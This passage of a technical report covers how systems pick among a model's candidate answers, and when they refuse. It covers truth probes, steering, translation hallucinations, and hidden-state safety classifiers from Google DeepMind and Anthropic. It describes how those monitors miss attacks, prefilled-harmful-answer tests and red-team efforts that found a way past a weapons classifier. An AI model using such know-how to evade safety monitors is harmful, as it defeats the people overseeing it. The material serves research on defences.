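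There are several reasons to expect token confidence to help less on factual questions. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a mistake in the first step of a solution lowered the model's confidence in the later steps, even though those steps were correct. A one-word answer has no later steps in which such a drop could appear. A false association can also make a model very confident, as when Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Neither study tested recall from memory. The closest test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the version of DeepConf in the table raised accuracy from the vote's 72.5% to 74.0% for DeepSeek-8B and from 72.2% to 72.5% for Qwen3-32B.

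### Reaching answers that the model never gives

When the right answer is missing from the list, the system has to change how it generates candidates. The clearest recent gains have come from letting the model reason before answering. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text that preceded it in its article. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not reliably recall 25–33% without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

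A model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band when asked which one played its first gig there. When the researchers turned such reversed questions into multiple choice, models chose the right answer as accurately as they did for questions in the usual direction. A selector might therefore identify some of these answers if another method could include them among the candidates.

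In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning raised coverage with up to 100 samples, in some cases nearly doubling it. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of factual questions. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Recalling related facts helped further. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong king without reasoning but answered correctly after listing the others.

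Facts recalled during reasoning can also guide selection. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose from 27.9% with ordinary reasoning to 31.3% when selection discarded any reasoning with an incorrect recalled fact. However, a model with web search checked those facts, so the gain came from outside evidence, not an internal signal. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also reports that, by default, reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they could, and proposes reinforcement learning as a remedy.

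Two older approaches change the model's computation directly. Inference-time intervention, from 2023, finds a direction *v* in the hidden states that separates true from false statements, then adds a multiple of it during generation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

DoLa, from the same year, compares the next-token predictions of the final layer with those of an earlier one and favours tokens whose probability has risen between them, on the idea that later layers add factual knowledge. Orgad and colleagues called DoLa's results promising in 2024, but they also found that probes transfer poorly between tasks, which makes it less likely that one steering direction will work for every kind of question. DoLa considers only tokens that the final layer already rates as fairly probable, so it would be unlikely to produce an answer such as "Volvo Buses", to which the model gave almost no probability.

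Steering creates a further problem if the same probe later chooses among the answers. If *v* is the probe's own weight vector *w*, and the probe reads the layer that was steered, its score before conversion to a probability becomes

$$w^{\top}(h + \alpha w) + b = w^{\top}h + b + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Steering raises the score by a fixed amount whether or not the answer is truer. This is metric bias again, so a fair comparison requires scoring the finished text with steering off.

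Retrieval can add candidates that the model would never produce from memory. It also gives the selector a document to check candidates against, which makes the task more like translation. The document may be wrong or irrelevant, but people can inspect it, unlike a hidden state.

A second model can also supply candidate answers. In Ashuach and colleagues' tests, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Exactly one was right on the other 20%, so always choosing the correct answer when there was one would beat the pair's average accuracy by about ten points. An internal score from one of the models would need to be checked for bias before it was used to choose between them. Wu and Monz found that a translation model's probability score favoured its own output, and a probe trained on one model's answers may misjudge the other's.

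## What changes when the aim is safety, and when should every candidate be refused?

A reranker that takes the highest-scoring candidate always returns something, even when every candidate is bad. In translation the damage is usually small, because the reader gets a clumsy sentence. But if every candidate gives a dangerous drug dose or instructions for a weapon, the system should return none of them.

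Adding a threshold *τ* makes this possible. If *ŷ* is the top candidate, the system returns

$$\begin{cases}\hat{y} & \text{if } r(x,\hat{y}) \ge \tau \\ \text{a refusal} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A refusal can be a message that declines the request, an admission of ignorance, or a handover to another system or a person.

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the top candidate is harmful, *H* the cost of a harmful output and *R* the cost of a refusal, and suppose that a harmless answer costs nothing. Releasing the candidate has an expected cost of *pH*, so the system should release it only if

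$$pH < R, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \frac{R}{H}.$$

If a harmful output is 100 times as bad as a refusal, the system should refuse any candidate with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Suppose three candidates have a 3%, 8% and 20% chance of being harmful. All three should be refused, but an ordinary reranker returns the one with the 3% chance, which is on average three times as bad as refusing.

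Reranking only requires the score to put the candidates in the right order, but deciding whether to refuse under this rule requires the score to give the actual level of risk. A probe that cannot rank the answers to a question can still help decide whether the system should answer the question.

A longer list can also weaken the protection, because each extra candidate is another chance for the filter to pass a harmful answer by mistake. A safer rule is to refuse the whole request once the first candidate, or a fixed share of the list, fails the filter. This rule will make the system refuse some requests for which it could have found a good answer.

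### Try again, or ask a different model?

A system that rejects a translation can produce another one. In the German–English study by Guerreiro and colleagues, this worked for most flagged translations, but it worked least well for fully detached hallucinations, which seem to have a different origin. The 44 distinct fully detached translations contained long passages that occurred often in the training data, though only four were exact copies of training sentences.

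Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested the effect of switching to a different model. They used three M2M-100 models, which have 418 million to 12 billion parameters and share the same training data, and SMaLL100, a small model trained to imitate the largest of the three.

The researchers translated between English and 32 other languages. For languages with little training data, hallucination rates averaged 15.2% for the smallest M2M-100 model, 11.2% for the largest and 2.4% for SMaLL100. Rates were close to zero for languages with plenty of data. Whenever one model hallucinated, another translated the sentence instead.

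A backup from the M2M-100 family fixed repetitive hallucinations more often than detached ones, which the researchers attribute to the shared training data. The largest model was particularly poor at fixing detached hallucinations from SMaLL100, which was trained to imitate it. SMaLL100 was a more useful backup for detached hallucinations, probably because it has a different architecture and was trained on a smaller, more balanced selection of the data.

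Two models from outside the family, the 3.3-billion-parameter translation model NLLB and the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, improved the translations much more, especially for languages with little training data. Repetitive hallucinations almost disappeared. NLLB may have helped partly because it is a better translator, but that is a less likely explanation for ChatGPT, which earlier work had found weak on these languages. The comparison relies on an automatic metric, COMET-22, not human ratings.

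Some of the shared errors were harmful. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text, and several models produced the same toxic text for unrelated source sentences. The researchers found exact matches for this text in the web data behind the training set. SMaLL100 had picked up some of these outputs from the model it imitated. If a language model's harmful answers come from its training data, a larger model trained on the same data is a weak safeguard.

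### Refusing answers that are probably false

On factual questions, a model can refuse by saying that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge test updated in October 2026, measures how often models guess instead. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and admissions of ignorance. The lowest rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

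The most accurate model is not always the safest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the October test, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

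If a model guesses readily, ten samples may all be guesses, leaving the reranker no "I don't know" to choose. The system then needs a separate score to decide when to refuse. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a probe for this purpose in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained it on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B for simple true and false statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They then drew 20 answers to each question in a set from TriviaQA and kept every answer that the probe rated more likely true than false.

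Accuracy rose from 55.3% for all the answers to 64.1% for the 80.3% that the probe kept. For every 100 answers, this works out as follows:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 51.4 | 28.8 |
| Rejected | 3.9 | 15.9 |

The probe rejected only 7% of the right answers, but it let through nearly two thirds of the wrong ones. On these figures, the filter is worth using only if a false answer is between about 1.2 and 2.8 times as bad as a refusal. If false answers are less harmful, it is better to release everything, because a fifth of the rejected answers were right. If they are more harmful, it would be better to refuse every question, because 36% of the answers that passed were false. A stricter threshold should work better when false answers are more harmful, but it would also reject more right answers.

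### Hidden-state classifiers for harmful content

Commercial products already use probes to detect harmful content. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. The probes read the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt. They can't rank candidate answers because they classify only the request, but they can show when to refuse every candidate.

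The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on validation data. Wrongly flagging ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missing attacks had a weight of 5, and wrongly flagging harmless security questions that resemble attacks had a weight of 2. It may seem odd to give false alarms ten times the weight of missed attacks, but real attacks are rare. If a share *π* of requests are attacks, a missed attack costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, the expected cost per request is

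$$\pi M \times \text{miss rate} + (1-\pi) F \times \text{false alarm rate}.$$

For example, suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A one-percentage-point rise in the false alarm rate is then about ten times as bad as the same rise in the miss rate.

The error rates on test data included the following:

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns |
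|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring tokens | 1.88% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The long prompts contained up to about a million tokens, most of them harmless, so averaging the probe's scores hid a harmful request. Using only the highest-scoring tokens caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 44% of the harmless ones. A long text gives the probe more chances to produce one unusually high score, just as a long candidate list does for a reranker. Scoring short windows of text largely avoided both problems.

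Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the hidden states it uses already exist. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe's result in clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error are wide. The researchers caution that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

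Anthropic's system also checks the answer while the model is writing it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built it to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and describe it in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and keeps a running average of its scores, so a single odd token does not trigger it. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

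In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so at most one query in 2,000 was wrongly flagged. The system used 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous safety classifiers.

The probe and the Haiku classifier work well together because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with people trying to obtain harmful answers, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also blocked more harmful answers than combining the two classifiers did, and it took less computation.

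These probes seem to perform better than Bao and colleagues' truth probe, although the tests are too different to compare directly. One likely reason is that harmful content is usually recognisable from the text itself, while a false answer can look just like a true one.

### Searching for a safe answer

Best-of-N can use a safety score to look for a harmless answer instead of refusing. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saffron-1*, tested this with Llama 3 8B as the generator and a small safety model, Llama Guard 3 1B, as the scorer. To make the test hard, they supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, which the generator then had to continue for up to 32 tokens. With equal computation, the share of attempts that still produced a harmful answer was:

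| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search guided by the safety score | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Best-of-N beat the two more elaborate searches, which often do better on reasoning problems. It scores each answer once, when it is complete. The other searches score many partial answers, which leaves less computation for generating alternatives. Saffron needs less computation for scoring because its scorer rates every possible next token in a single run.

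Widening Saffron's search reduced harmful answers, but slowly. On the HEx-PHI requests, their share fell from 82.7% with a search width of 1 to 49.7% with 16 and 33.6% with 64. Each doubling removed about 14% of the remaining harmful answers. At that rate, getting below 1% would take a width of hundreds of millions. Some requests probably make nearly every continuation harmful, as the reranking laws would suggest.

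These are small, older models under a severe attack, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of returning a fixed refusal whenever every candidate scores badly. In several of Qiu and colleagues' examples, the safe answer the search found was a refusal, which the system could have produced without searching. Searching is more useful when an answer can be both safe and helpful. When a user asked about suicide, for example, Saffron found a reply that offered support and suggested a crisis line.

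### How many tests does a rare harm need?

A selector may have to keep harmful outputs below one in 10,000, and a test of a few hundred questions cannot show whether it does. If each output is harmful with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, this chance must be at most 5%, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

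For a failure rate of one in 10,000, that means about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, supporting the same conclusion takes about 47,000 trials. With best-of-100 sampling, 30,000 trials would require three million candidates. Testing with shorter lists would take less compute, but it could miss rare errors that the reranker scores highly.

Comparing two selectors takes even more trials. If one fails once in 10,000 outputs and the other once in 20,000, a test needs roughly 470,000 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

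The grader's errors can also distort the result. If it detects only half of the harmful outputs, 30,000 trials with no recorded failure show only that the true rate is probably below two in 10,000. People will also have about 30 false alarms to review from those trials if the grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000.

Cunningham and colleagues' test shows that even a very large study can yield little evidence. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, people made about 198,000 attempts to get past the final system and found one serious weakness, a method that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testing of the previous system had found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The new rate is less than a third of the old one, but if the systems were equally secure and attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the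 new system about 15% of the time.

The attempts were not independent, because testers learn from earlier ones. They also came from people looking for weaknesses, so the result does not give the rate of harm in ordinary use. Researchers could estimate that rate from a random sample of ordinary traffic, but most requests would be harmless, so they would learn little about dangerous ones. They would learn more per trial by testing only risky requests, though to estimate the overall rate they would also need to know how common such requests are.

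### Buying evidence for a few candidates

When the top candidate is too risky to release, checking it further may be better than refusing immediately. Take the earlier candidate with a 3% chance of being harmful, where a harmful output is as bad as 100 refusals. Suppose a check catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones. If we refuse only when the candidate fails the check, the expected loss is about 0.38 refusals, compared with 1 for refusing immediately and 3 for releasing it unchecked. The check is therefore worth running if it adds a loss of less than about 0.62 refusals. For a candidate with a very low or very high risk, the same check might be wasted because it would not change the decision.

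Often people can verify parts of an answer but not the whole. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Best-of-Evidence*, using questions about medical images. For example, some candidate answers may place an abnormality in the left lung and others in the right. A single check of the location supports one group and counts against the other.

The method starts with scores based on how often each answer appears among the candidates. After a check, it updates the score *s* of each candidate that the result supports or contradicts:

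$$\operatorname{logit} s_{\text{new}} = \operatorname{logit} s \pm \operatorname{logit} \kappa, \qquad \operatorname{logit} s = \log\frac{s}{1-s},$$

where *κ* measures how well that kind of check separates right candidates from wrong ones. If *κ* is 0.7, a candidate with a score of 0.5 moves up to 0.7 when the result supports it and down to 0.3 when the result contradicts it. If *κ* is 0.5, the check is uninformative and the score stays the same. The method buys the check with the largest expected effect on the best score per unit of cost, and stops when no affordable check seems worthwhile.

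In theory, checking the claims that candidates share can take far fewer checks than checking each candidate as a whole. Suppose 64 candidates represent every combination of six yes-or-no facts, and exactly one combination is right. Six perfect checks, one for each fact, would identify it. Checking whole candidates one at a time would take 60 checks to reach a 95% chance of success.

The practical gains were small. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 candidates per question and had a larger model from the same family judge claims about the image. Accuracy on four sets of questions rose by 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points over a majority vote, and on two of the four the gain was within the margin of error. The larger model's judgements of single claims were barely better than chance, with *κ* between 0.50 and 0.54. Its judgements of whole answers were better, at 0.61 to 0.72, but the method counted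 each one as two single-claim judgements. The researchers estimated *κ* on the same data they used to measure accuracy, which may have made the results look better than they would on new questions.

Best-of-Evidence scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a system could not compare them directly with a threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The method also always returns one of its candidates. On one set of questions, the majority vote was wrong 1,333 times, and in 706 of those cases none of the 16 candidates was right. Better evidence could not have helped the system choose a right answer in those 706 cases, but it might have shown that the system should refuse.
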